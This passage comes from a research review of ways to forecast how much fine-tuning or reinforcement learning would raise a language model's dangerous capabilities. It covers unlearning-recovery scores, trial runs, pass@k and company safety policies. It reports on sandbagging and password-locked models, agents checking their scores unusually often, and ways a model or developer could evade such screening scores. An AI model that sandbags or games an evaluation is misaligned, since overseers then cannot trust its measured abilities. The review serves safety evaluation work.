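| Share of forgotten facts that returned | 0.35 |
| The same, among models unlearned by the same method | 0.45 |
| The same, with a broader list of answer words | 0.71 |
| Share that returned, among models that passed an output test of forgetting | 0.18 |
| Number of training steps needed | −0.70 |

A score computed before retraining partly predicts what retraining recovers. It predicted how quickly a model would recover better than how much. It also added information beyond ordinary tests, since the correlation of 0.35 fell only to 0.33 after the researchers controlled for the models' output scores. But the correlation was just 0.18 among models that appeared to have forgotten, and an evaluator is most likely to be wrong about those models.

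J-Access could not predict which individual facts would return. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and the model's own probability for the correct answer did slightly better at 0.58. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts, so retraining on a few facts reopens it for others. If so, an evaluator might be able to forecast how much knowledge of a whole subject would return, but not which dangerous facts it would include.

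The score stopped being a useful guide when the researchers trained models to lower it. J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the facts harder for the score to detect. PARS may have avoided this on the news articles because it keeps retraining its probes as the model changes. Either way, a developer who has optimised a model against a score can no longer use that score as a forecast.

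Another measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, was more reliable. It copies activations between runs to test whether the forgotten knowledge still has an effect. In the eight settings that Song and colleagues list, its ranking correlated with recovery at about 0.88, and the score did not improve when they trained against J-Access. However, they had chosen several of those settings because their depth scores were very high or very low, which makes them easier to rank.

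### Predicting recovery from weight changes

A developer who still has the model from before unlearning can also look at which weights changed. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that unlearning lasts when it changes weights that matter for the unwanted material and spares those that matter for everything else. They call their score FRAG:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

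D lists the squared change in each weight. F estimates how important each weight is for the unwanted material, and R estimates the same for the wanted material, both based on the weight's size and the activations it receives. Cos is cosine similarity. A high FRAG should mean less relearning.

Across 30 models, FRAG's correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Without the models made with the researchers' own unlearning method, which follows the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

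These strong correlations come mostly from the difference between two kinds of method. Methods that delete selected weights get high scores and relearn little, while methods that change many weights slightly get scores near zero. Within the second group, FRAG can be badly wrong. For the smaller of the two model sizes, the average results for four such methods are in exactly the reverse of the predicted order, with RMU having the highest FRAG and relearning the most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score is poor at separating methods within this group.

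FRAG also correctly ranked three unlearned versions of a 14-billion-parameter model by how much hacking knowledge they regained after retraining, as measured by a multiple-choice test. The version with the lowest FRAG score regained 7.3 points, and the other two regained nothing. The retraining used only harmless material, so it was a mild attack, and three models are too few to give much confidence in the ranking.

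### The missing test

No published study appears to compute a score from the frozen representations of many models and compare it with how much fine-tuning improves a dangerous capability in each. BioRiskEval includes a probe, fine-tuning and a relevant capability, but for only one model. Song and colleagues make a proper forecast across many models, but the knowledge involved is about fictional authors. The test of FRAG on hacking knowledge covers only three models and requires their earlier weights.

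Much of what such a study needs already exists. Che and colleagues released 64 of their models and measured how the models respond to fine-tuning. Researchers could compute probe accuracy, LogME and J-Access for each one and test whether any score predicts the gains better than assuming that all the removed knowledge comes back. Since all the models started from the same version of Llama, which had the knowledge, a good result would show that a score can distinguish deep removal from shallow. It would not show that the score can identify a model that never had the knowledge, or predict how easily such a model could learn it.

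## Short trial runs and repeated sampling as rival predictors

An evaluator who doubts a score computed from a frozen model can train the model briefly and see how it responds, or sample many answers to each question and count the correct ones. In published tests, both have predicted results after further training more accurately than the model's current score did. But the trial-run methods have relied on results from many earlier fine-tuning runs, and repeated sampling mainly helps predict the results of reinforcement learning.

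### A trial run of 100 steps

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) forecasts the result of a planned fine-tuning run from 14 properties of its dataset and ten measurements from a 100-step trial run. The dataset properties include its size, its share of near-duplicates and how well the original model predicts its text. The trial measurements include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how far the weights move. A predictor made of many small decision trees, trained on past runs with known results, converts these 24 numbers into a forecast.

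The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA more than 1,300 times, varying the data and training settings, and tested each result on MMLU. They kept 370 runs out of the predictor's training. On those runs, the forecasts had these root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight:

| Basis of the forecast | Error | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
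| Extrapolating the loss from the trial run | 7.43 points | 33% |
| Original model's perplexity on the data | 6.58 points | 33% |
| Dataset properties only | 3.50 points | 49% |
| Trial-run measurements only | 3.38 points | 56% |
| Accuracy of smaller models | 2.11 points | 86% |
| Dataset properties and trial run together | 1.47 points | 95% |

Every run started from the same model, and so from the same score, which means forecasts of the gain would have the same error as forecasts of the final score. Few other forecasts of what fine-tuning will do to a language model are this accurate. The trial run took about 8 minutes, while full fine-tuning took roughly three hours. Doubling the length of the trial run barely improved the forecasts.

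But this task was easier than forecasting an elicitation gap. The results varied so much that predicting the average every time would have given an error of about 17 points. Part of that variation came from failed runs, including one that scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues note that failures are often easier to detect than successes, but an evaluator cares most about the successes. When the researchers used the forecasts to pick out runs that would score above 70%, they missed 16% of those runs.

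Elicitable capability is also the best score achievable within a budget, whereas TuneAhead forecasts the result of one run with particular data and settings. An evaluator could forecast hundreds of possible runs and take the highest forecast. But the highest of many forecasts is likely to be an overestimate, so this would tend to overstate the gap, unless the list of runs left out the methods that work best.

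Most of the evidence comes from this one model. The researchers also built predictors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 400 runs and for the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B from 450, with errors of 5.02 and 3.75 points. They had to train a new predictor for each model, and they warn that a predictor may not work on a substantially different model. To predict a dangerous ability, an evaluator would therefore have to do hundreds of full fine-tuning runs and test each resulting model for that ability before the predictor could make forecasts with little compute.

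### Short trainings on unrelated tasks

Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about models with equal scores, tried to avoid training on the target task. They train four separate copies of a model for eight steps each, using a different artificial task for each copy, such as rewriting symbols or adding up entries in a table. They measure the model on mathematics, programming, science, reading and general text before and after this training. They then use the five initial scores and the 20 changes to predict how the model would respond to eight steps of training on a real task, such as school mathematics.

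The method uses results from other model families to link the artificial tasks to the real one. In one version, the forecast is a weighted sum of the four measured responses. Suppose the short trainings change a model's mathematics score by 2, 0, 1 and −1, and in other families, mathematics training had about half the effect of the first short training plus the full effect of the third. The forecast is then 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. A second version uses an ordinary regression on all 20 changes.

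They developed the method on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, predicting each family from the other two. For GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B, they fixed every prediction before training the models on the real tasks, so they could not adjust the method to fit the results. The errors below are in standard deviations of the responses in the families used for fitting:

| Predicted family | Current scores | Average response of other families | Weighted sum | Regression |
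|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Mistral and OLMo | 9.99 | 7.91 | 7.78 | 7.77 |
| GLM | 1.339 | 0.939 | 0.624 | 0.712 |
| Granite | 1.172 | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.544 |

On Granite, the regression using short trainings had an error of 0.544, compared with 1.172 for predictions from current scores. But current scores were a weak baseline. Averaging how other families had responded at the same stage of the experiment gave an error of 0.692 without any measurement of Granite. The short trainings improved on that average by about a fifth on Granite, but hardly at all in development.

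The forecasts also did not reliably predict the direction of an effect. On GLM, the weighted sum got the direction wrong for all 28 effects of science training that were large enough to judge. The researchers repeated the science training four more times, and the model's science score moved the same way each time, so chance does not explain the errors. The regression used the same measurements and got all 28 right. On Granite, however, the regression's balanced accuracy on direction was 0.54, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The weighted sum reached 0.66, about the same as using current scores. An evaluator would therefore have to choose a version without knowing which would fail.

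Each family in the study is a single model with 27 slightly different checkpoints, and both the measurements and the outcomes come from very short training. In a smaller experiment on GLM, a version that combined current scores with the 20 changes had 45% lower error than current scores alone when predicting four steps of training, but only 25% lower when predicting sixteen. This drop suggests that the method may not work well for runs of thousands of steps. The study also measured outcomes by the probability the model assigned to correct answers, and a higher probability may not lead to better answers.

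The method does not save computing time in these experiments, since its four training runs take 32 steps in total and training directly on a real task takes eight. Its advantage is that an evaluator would not have to train the new model on dangerous material. The evaluator would still need correct answers to measure the dangerous ability, and someone would need to have already trained other models on the dangerous task.

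Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found in *PoEM* that versions of a model trained by reinforcement learning for different rewards often vary along only a few directions, so a weighted combination of existing versions can approximate the model that a new reward would produce, without further reinforcement learning. They tested this mainly on open-ended writing, with additional experiments on mathematics, tool use and images. Using the method to forecast a dangerous ability would also give the evaluator a working approximation of the dangerous model, which would remove one of the main safety advantages of forecasting.

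### How much a model learns from its examples

Real training can also help to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length for this purpose. It measures how much information a model absorbs from its training examples that also helps it with new ones.

The unit is the bit. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2, its loss on that answer is 1 bit, and if the probability is 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. For n training examples, the measure is

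EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n · final test loss

Each loss in the bracket is the model's loss on an example just before it first trains on that example. The final test loss is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

The formula can be interpreted in terms of sending messages. Two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and one sends the other the correct answers. The sender compresses each answer using the model's predictions, and then both people train their copies on it. The bracket is the total number of bits sent. The second term is the number of bits it would take to send the same number of new answers using the trained model. The difference is the amount of information the model has absorbed from training.

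Take two invented models that start with the same loss and end with the same loss:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer before training | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Number of training examples | 4 | 1,000 |
| Total loss on first exposure | 3 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 4 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Final test loss per answer | 0.25 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Excess description length | 4 − 4 × 0.25 = 3 bits | 1,500 − 1,000 × 0.25 = 1,250 bits |

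Models A and B both improved by 2.75 bits per answer, but A needed 3 bits of information to do so and B needed 1,250. A probably had the ability already, while B had to learn it. Testing each model before and after training would have given the same results for both.

Memorising training examples does not add to the excess description length. If the labels are coin flips, a model has a loss of 1 bit on each label when it first sees it and still has a loss of 1 bit on each new example after training, so the excess is zero even if the model has memorised the whole training set.

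How the measure grows with more data also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, the first examples contribute most, so the average per example falls from the start, whereas in teaching it can rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task with K separate concepts, each learned from a single example. The average peaks after about 1.8 × K examples, or roughly 180 when K is 100. Learning the answer format can hide this pattern early on, so a very short trial run might misclassify a model.

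*Bits That Count* supports the distinction with experiments showing that elicitation needs far less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance. In a causal test, the researchers first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with a mathematical operator. The target task then needed about 10 to 100 times less information and showed the pattern typical of elicitation. The tests covered Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights.

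Excess description length can't be computed for a frozen model because both parts of the formula come from training, so it can describe a run in progress but not forecast one beforehand. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether its values early in training can predict the highest performance a model will reach. The measure also depends on the learning rate and other training choices, and so far it applies only to supervised fine-tuning.

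An average over a broad test can also hide a dangerous improvement. If a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits per answer but applies to only 1% of the test questions, the average improvement is 0.05 bits. To detect it, an evaluator would need a test that concentrates on the dangerous questions.

An evaluator could also look for latent abilities with a very limited trial run that trains only a few weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 random weights recovered up to half of the performance gap that the researchers had measured by full fine-tuning. For a new model, the evaluator would not know the size of that gap. If training 100 weights raised the model's score by 10 points, and this was at most half of the gap, the gap would be at least 20 points but could be 60. A small gain would not rule out a large gap, since an ability that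 has to be taught may require training many more weights.

### Many attempts at the same question

Repeated sampling requires no training. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a question with probability p = 0.02 on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k = 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

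Pass@k can distinguish models with the same pass@1. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each question, while another always solves 2% of the questions and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, but their pass@64 scores are 73% and 2%, respectively. Reinforcement learning gets much more useful signal from the first model, because the second never succeeds on the questions it still needs to learn.

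In practice, evaluators don't know p. They sample n answers to a question, count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs. Three of these leave out the correct answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

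Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether pass@64 predicts results after reinforcement learning. They gave copies of the same model different supervised fine-tuning, varying either the amount of training or the choice of examples. They then trained every copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each copy they repeated this at least four times and kept the best result, which suits a forecast of elicitable capability. The Spearman correlations with the final pass@1, averaged over seven mathematics tests, were:

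| Model | What varied beforehand | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Amount of training | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Amount of training | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 clearly beat a ranking by current scores in all four cases, which many transferability scores have not been shown to do. It can also forecast the final score itself, but only after some of the copies have been through reinforcement learning and can be used for calibration. When Kang and colleagues calibrated it on half of the copies, it explained between 57% and 98% of the variation in the others. The method might work less well across unrelated models. There was an exception even within one family, as copies of Qwen3-4B-base had very different scores after supervised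 fine-tuning but almost the same scores after reinforcement learning. They left Qwen3 out of the main comparison.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the pretraining of a model with a billion weights. On two mathematics tests, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. They suggest using pass@k before training as a low-compute check of whether reinforcement learning will improve performance.

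But a higher final score does not always mean a larger gain. On the harder of the two tests, a model with four billion weights started and finished higher than the smaller one but gained no more. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining data had a much larger effect on the gain than increasing model size. With some of the earliest checkpoints, reinforcement learning worked in some runs and failed in others that differed only in their random seed, so no measurement of the starting checkpoint could have predicted which runs would work.

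### What repeated sampling can miss

Researchers disagree about whether pass@k at a large k is a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two mathematics tests in which the trained model solved only 0–1% of problems that the starting model could not, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger gain for a model trained to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Of about 300 problems, it solved 33 that its starting model had missed in 256 attempts, and missed only one that the starting model had solved. The starting model's score was still rising at 256 attempts, so it might have solved some of the 33 with more. But an evaluator who treated pass@256 as the limit would have predicted at most 86%, and the trained model reached 96%.

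Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as shifting probability between strategies that a model already has. It proves that once those strategies are specialised enough, any update that raises average pass@1 must make some questions harder for the model. The elicitation gap could then be positive when measured with one attempt per question and negative with 256. Bansal and colleagues saw pass@32 fall only when supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained checkpoint.

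A more serious limitation for safety is that a low pass@k is a poor predictor of what supervised fine-tuning could achieve. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, when only final answers earn a reward, improving much on the starting model takes exponentially many reward checks in the worst case. Someone who has worked solutions can avoid this problem by training on them. The password-locked models that output random tokens are an extreme case, since their pass@k would be close to zero even though they still have the full ability.

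Pass@64 is useless for multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, because random guessing among four options scores almost 100%. It needs tasks where a lucky guess is very unlikely and a grader that can recognise success. Detecting rare abilities also takes many samples. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For a hacking task that takes hours, that many attempts could cost more than a trial run.

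### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with the main scores from earlier sections, assuming that an evaluator wants to forecast a dangerous ability:

| Method | Access | Hazardous data | Cost | What it predicts | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, LogME, H-score and similar | Activations | Labelled examples | One pass through the data | Mostly the order of models after fine-tuning | Image networks and small language models, mainly on classification |
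| Kernel approximation | Gradients | Training examples | A gradient for each example | Score or loss after fine-tuning | Mainly classification, with up to 34 billion weights |
| Sparse-autoencoder score | Activations and an autoencoder | A few worked solutions | Low if the autoencoder exists | Size of side effects on other subjects | Three chat models |
| J-Access | Activations and internal derivatives | Forgotten answers | No fine-tuning | Recovery after unlearning | Public unlearned models, on invented facts |
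| TuneAhead | Permission to train | Training data, a test and earlier results | 100 steps, after hundreds of full runs | Final score of one planned run | 370 runs of one model, with smaller tests on two others |
| Four short trainings | Permission to train | Test answers and results from other families | 32 steps | Change after eight steps of training | Three development families and two sealed ones |
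| Excess description length | Permission to train | Training and test examples | The run itself | Nothing beforehand, but it separates elicitation from teaching | Models with up to 14 billion weights |
| Pass@k | Outputs | Questions and a grader | Dozens to thousands of attempts per question | Score after reinforcement learning | Mainly mathematics, with up to 12 billion weights |

These methods' reported accuracies are not comparable because the methods predict different things on different models. Neither TuneAhead nor the four short trainings were compared with LogME or a linear probe on the same runs, and Kang and colleagues did not compare pass@64 with any activation-based score.

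The LENSLLM study described earlier comes closest to a direct comparison. Short fine-tuning runs ranked models far better than the models' scores before fine-tuning did, and adding the kernel improved the ranking only slightly. This suggests that a short fine-tuning run is the better predictor, and that information from the unchanged model improves the prediction slightly.

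## What a forecast could do in a safety evaluation

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on how an evaluator uses it. A ten-point error matters little if the evaluator is choosing which fine-tuning run to start first, but it matters a great deal if they are deciding that a model needs no fine-tuning run at all. The required accuracy also depends on what the evaluator has to show, and developers and regulators now have written rules about that.

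### What the rules ask about fine-tuning

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators try to approximate everything that the adversary in a given threat scenario could extract from a model. They test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding. How much they do to draw out the model's capabilities depends on the access people will have, and OpenAI names fine-tuning as a step for models whose weights it will release. OpenAI may have to reassess an older model if it releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune it.

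OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. When a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI lets evaluators either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. A good forecast could supply that upper bound.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it because its model Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

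Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, does not specifically require fine-tuning. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current in December.

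Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence about each model's capabilities and its reasoning about the danger. This version covers fine-tuning indirectly, through a recommendation about models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that attackers, including those who modify the weights, will not become much more dangerous by using the model or stealing its weights.

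Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. It also could not confidently predict how large a buffer its models had. It thought the risk was minimal at the time, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

The European Union's rules are broader. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve, and they list fine-tuning among the techniques. According to the European Commission, the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies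 can use other ways to show that they comply with the underlying law, and gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

How much fine-tuning is enough is still an open question, according to Google DeepMind's researchers. A forecaster who wants to support one of these assessments therefore has to choose an adversary and state the adversary's budget. For example, a forecast that fine-tuning would add 20 points isn't usable until it specifies who could achieve this and with what resources, such as a skilled team with $50,000 and public data.

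### What people could extract and what the model may be hiding

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes for which evaluators use the same elicitation techniques. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could achieve by prompting or modifying a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if it behaves dangerously in real use in ways that testing did not reveal, for instance because it was sandbagging.

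To estimate the most that people could unlock from a model, an evaluator mostly has to compare their labor and skill with a red team's. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and be more skilled. This comparison works while conditions stay fixed. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as fine-tuning methods improve. Once the weights are public, the red team cannot stand in for all the future researchers who could use them. A transferability score has the same weakness, because researchers can only calibrate it on the fine-tuning methods they have.

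Setting a limit on what the model itself can do takes a longer argument. The argument assumes that a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform on the training tasks, that training would penalize this, and that the penalty would remove the behavior. Any of these assumptions can fail. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, and the model does badly on a test of colluding with other AI systems. Redwood Research points out that the model may be sandbagging on that task alone, so training on the other tasks may not have affected the behavior.

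Training can also fail because the examples are too weak. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. An agent trained to imitate the humans might therefore do worse than one that follows its own strategy.

The UK AI Security Institute addresses the collusion problem by training the model on examples from the test itself. But this may teach the model a skill it did not have. Redwood Research suspects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever it sees the date 2024. Teaching a new skill is not a problem when the aim is to limit what misusers could do, since they could teach the model too, but it makes the result too high when the aim is to find out what the model is hiding.

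A forecaster therefore has to know which limit the evaluator wants. For Oak, one of the sandbagging models in the institute's auditing game, the right answer was about 35 points if the evaluator wanted what people could extract with that training, and 13 if the evaluator wanted what the red team had hidden.

### Choosing what to fine-tune for first

An evaluator who is worried about twenty dangerous abilities but can afford only seven fine-tuning runs has to decide what order to test them in. A score only needs to be better than chance to improve that order. Ranking mistakes also do little harm if the evaluator tests the remaining abilities before release.

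Such a score could fit into OpenAI's existing process. Every covered model goes through automated tests with preset warning levels. An internal advisory group then reviews the results and can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. A score computed during the automated tests could help the group decide what the experts should examine.

The evaluator has to compare different tasks for one model, which is difficult because scores such as LEEP partly reflect how each test was built.

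The evaluator can also choose which abilities to test first by asking experts which would do the most harm, or by checking which improved most when someone fine-tuned the previous model in the same family. A score is worth computing only if it improves on these methods. If the money runs out after seven runs, nobody tests the other thirteen abilities, and the evaluator has in effect cleared them by ranking them last.

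### Warning that a test score is too low

A score can also show that an ordinary test has understated a model's abilities, even if it does not accurately forecast the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A linear probe on its frozen representations picks the right option for 80% of new questions, while the same probe on an unrelated model of similar size gets only 35%. The model has evidently learned something that it does not use in its answers, and training one new layer is enough to use it. The evaluator therefore has reason not to rely on the 30% result, even without knowing how much full fine-tuning would improve it.

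The warning would be much weaker without the comparison model, as the control in BioRiskEval showed. Even a real signal may show only that the model could learn to recognize correct answers, not to produce them. A warning should therefore lead to a trial run or full fine-tuning, not directly to a decision against release.

The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence than a warning. A high probe score, checked against a comparison model and on new questions, shows that at least one simple method can get the answer out of the representation, while a low score shows only that this method failed on the layers and examples the evaluator tried. The answer might depend on a combination of features that a linear probe cannot read, as in the exclusive-or example. The model may also lack the ability but be easy to teach.

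Real fine-tuning has the same asymmetry. A successful run proves that the model can reach that score, but a failed run may only have used the wrong data or learning rate. A low transferability score is even weaker evidence that the model can't reach it, because it only predicts the result of such a run.

Redwood Research suggests other warning signs that an evaluator could use alongside a probe. One is that a model performs below the trend set by earlier models, although many abilities follow no smooth trend. Another is a growing gap between how well a model predicts text and how well it generates its own. Like a high probe score, these signs justify a closer look, but their absence proves little.

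### Replacing fine-tuning

The best argument for using a forecast instead of fine-tuning is that many evaluators will not fine-tune, because they lack the staff, the dangerous data or a secure place to keep the resulting model. Even a mediocre forecast might be better than publishing only the score the model gets without fine-tuning and letting readers assume that the model can do no more.

The argument is stronger for small updates. OpenAI ordinarily requires no new safety measures for a fine-tuned or distilled version of a model it has found to be below its High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. An evaluator could fine-tune the original model thoroughly, compute a score for it, and compute the same score for each update. A clear rise in the score would be a reason to test again. This is much easier than forecasting for an unfamiliar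 model, because the two models are nearly the same and the evaluator already has a fine-tuning result for the original.

But an unchanged score does not show that the update is safe. An update can change how quickly a model learns without changing what a probe reads, as the rescaling by Rosati and colleagues did. Few developers would rescale a model by accident, but someone could do it deliberately to get the model past a screening.

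Replacing fine-tuning with a forecast also saves less than it seems to, because researchers still have to fine-tune other models on the dangerous task, or something close to it, to turn a score into a forecast in points. If cost is the main obstacle, a trial run is probably a better substitute, since it at least measures how the model responds to training.

On current evidence, a forecast should not replace fine-tuning for a model that would be dangerous to release by mistake. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune can still publish the forecast next to the ordinary test score and say plainly that nobody has measured the elicitable capability.

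### A screening example

Suppose an evaluator wants to screen one model on 20 tasks. Fine-tuning within the stated budget would make it dangerous on 4 of them, but the evaluator does not know which. The transferability score catches 75% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 25% of the others. These rates are invented, and no published study has measured them for dangerous capabilities. On average the result is:

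| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous after fine-tuning | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Not dangerous | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

If the evaluator fine-tunes only for the 7 flagged tasks, the score saves 13 runs but clears one dangerous task. Any given cleared task then has a 1 in 13 chance of being dangerous, or 7.7%, compared with 20% before the screening.

The 7.7% understates the problem if the evaluator needs all the cleared tasks to be safe. If the score has an independent 25% chance of missing each dangerous task, the chance that it catches all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. So the evaluator would clear at least one dangerous task in roughly two out of three such screenings.

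Whether this is acceptable depends on what a miss costs. Suppose each fine-tuning run costs $100,000, including data and expert time. Skipping 13 runs saves $1.3 million and leads to one miss on average, so the screening is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than $1.3 million.

If a company used the screening to choose which customer-service skills to train, missing one might mean a few weeks' delay, and the savings would be well worth it. Missing a dangerous capability could do much more harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a missed capability had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $20 million, about 15 times the savings.

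The same score is much more useful if the evaluator can do only seven runs in any case. Seven tasks chosen at random would include 1.4 of the four dangerous ones on average, while the seven flagged tasks include three. The error rates are the same, but the evaluator is now using the score to choose which tasks to run, not to reduce the number of runs. The evaluator should still report the other 13 tasks as untested.

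The evaluator could make clearing tasks safer by flagging them at a lower score. If this caught all four dangerous tasks but also flagged 10 of the 16 others, the evaluator would avoid only 6 runs. The score would have to be much more accurate to bring the risk among cleared tasks below 1% while wrongly flagging only a quarter of the safe ones. It would have to catch about 97% of the dangerous tasks.

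### How to validate a score

Evaluators would need a study that measures these error rates before relying on them. Researchers would compute scores for many models on many tasks, turn each score into a forecast, and then fine-tune the models to see how much they improve. Most of the tasks could be harmless, but researchers could also test a smaller number of hazardous ones under tight security to check that the error rates are similar.

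Forecasters should commit to their predictions before training starts, as Liu and colleagues did for the GLM and Granite models. Otherwise they can try many layers, formulas and combinations and report whichever fits best, which probably made some earlier probe results look better than they were. They should also develop the method on some model families and test it on others, because an evaluator will usually be working with a model from a new family.

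Each forecast needs a stated budget for training data, compute and attempts per question. It would be sensible to use at least two budgets, perhaps a few hundred dollars with public data and a much larger sum with expert help. A score might predict the gains from the small budget but fail on the large one, where more of the gain comes from teaching the model new skills.

A separate team should do the fine-tuning, trying several methods and learning rates. It should choose the best run on one set of questions and measure that run's gain on another, so that luck does not inflate the result. If the team trains the model badly, forecasts that are too low will look accurate.

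The main result should be the forecast's error in percentage points, not a rank correlation. The direction of the error also matters. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60%. If the forecast is 65% and the model reaches 50%, the evaluator wastes a fine-tuning run. If the forecast is 50% and the model reaches 65%, the evaluator may clear a dangerous model. Both errors are 15 points, so averaging the sizes of the errors would not distinguish them.

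Forecasters could also give an upper bound that the fine-tuned score should exceed in only 5% of cases. Over 200 cases, about 10 scores should exceed their bounds. If 30 do, the bounds are too low to use for a model that may be sandbagging.

The study would also have to compare the representation-based score with simpler forecasts, such as adding other models' average gain from fine-tuning to the model's current performance, assuming that all removed knowledge returns, or extrapolating from a short fine-tuning run. If these predict as well, the evaluator has no reason to look at the representations.

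The models should include some with hidden capabilities, since ordinary tests mislead most in those cases. Redwood Research outlines a stress test of this kind, based on the work with password-locked models. Researchers build a model that underperforms in a mock evaluation, apply their elicitation method, and check whether the method predicts what the model does in a mock deployment. The same models could test a forecast. The study should also include models that never had the knowledge, so that it measures false alarms too.

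Such models are imperfect stand-ins because their makers designed them all to underperform, and a model that came to sandbag by itself might do so differently. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples would largely address this concern. It is less optimistic about abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, because researchers cannot build a test around an ability they have never observed. For such an ability, a forecast that looks too high might be correct, because the fine-tuning may have failed to bring the ability out.

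Testing enough cases is likely to be the largest expense. To show with 95% confidence that a score catches at least 97% of dangerous cases, researchers would need to test it on about 100 dangerous cases without a miss. If one in five combinations of model and task is dangerous, as in the screening example, they would have to fine-tune for about 500 combinations to find that many. The cases also have to be reasonably independent, so 27 checkpoints of one model would provide far less evidence than 27 models.

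A validated score would not stay valid forever. J-Access became misleading when researchers trained models to lower it, so developers would have to keep the score out of training. Fine-tuning methods will also improve, so evaluators would need to repeat at least part of the study with each new generation of models and methods.
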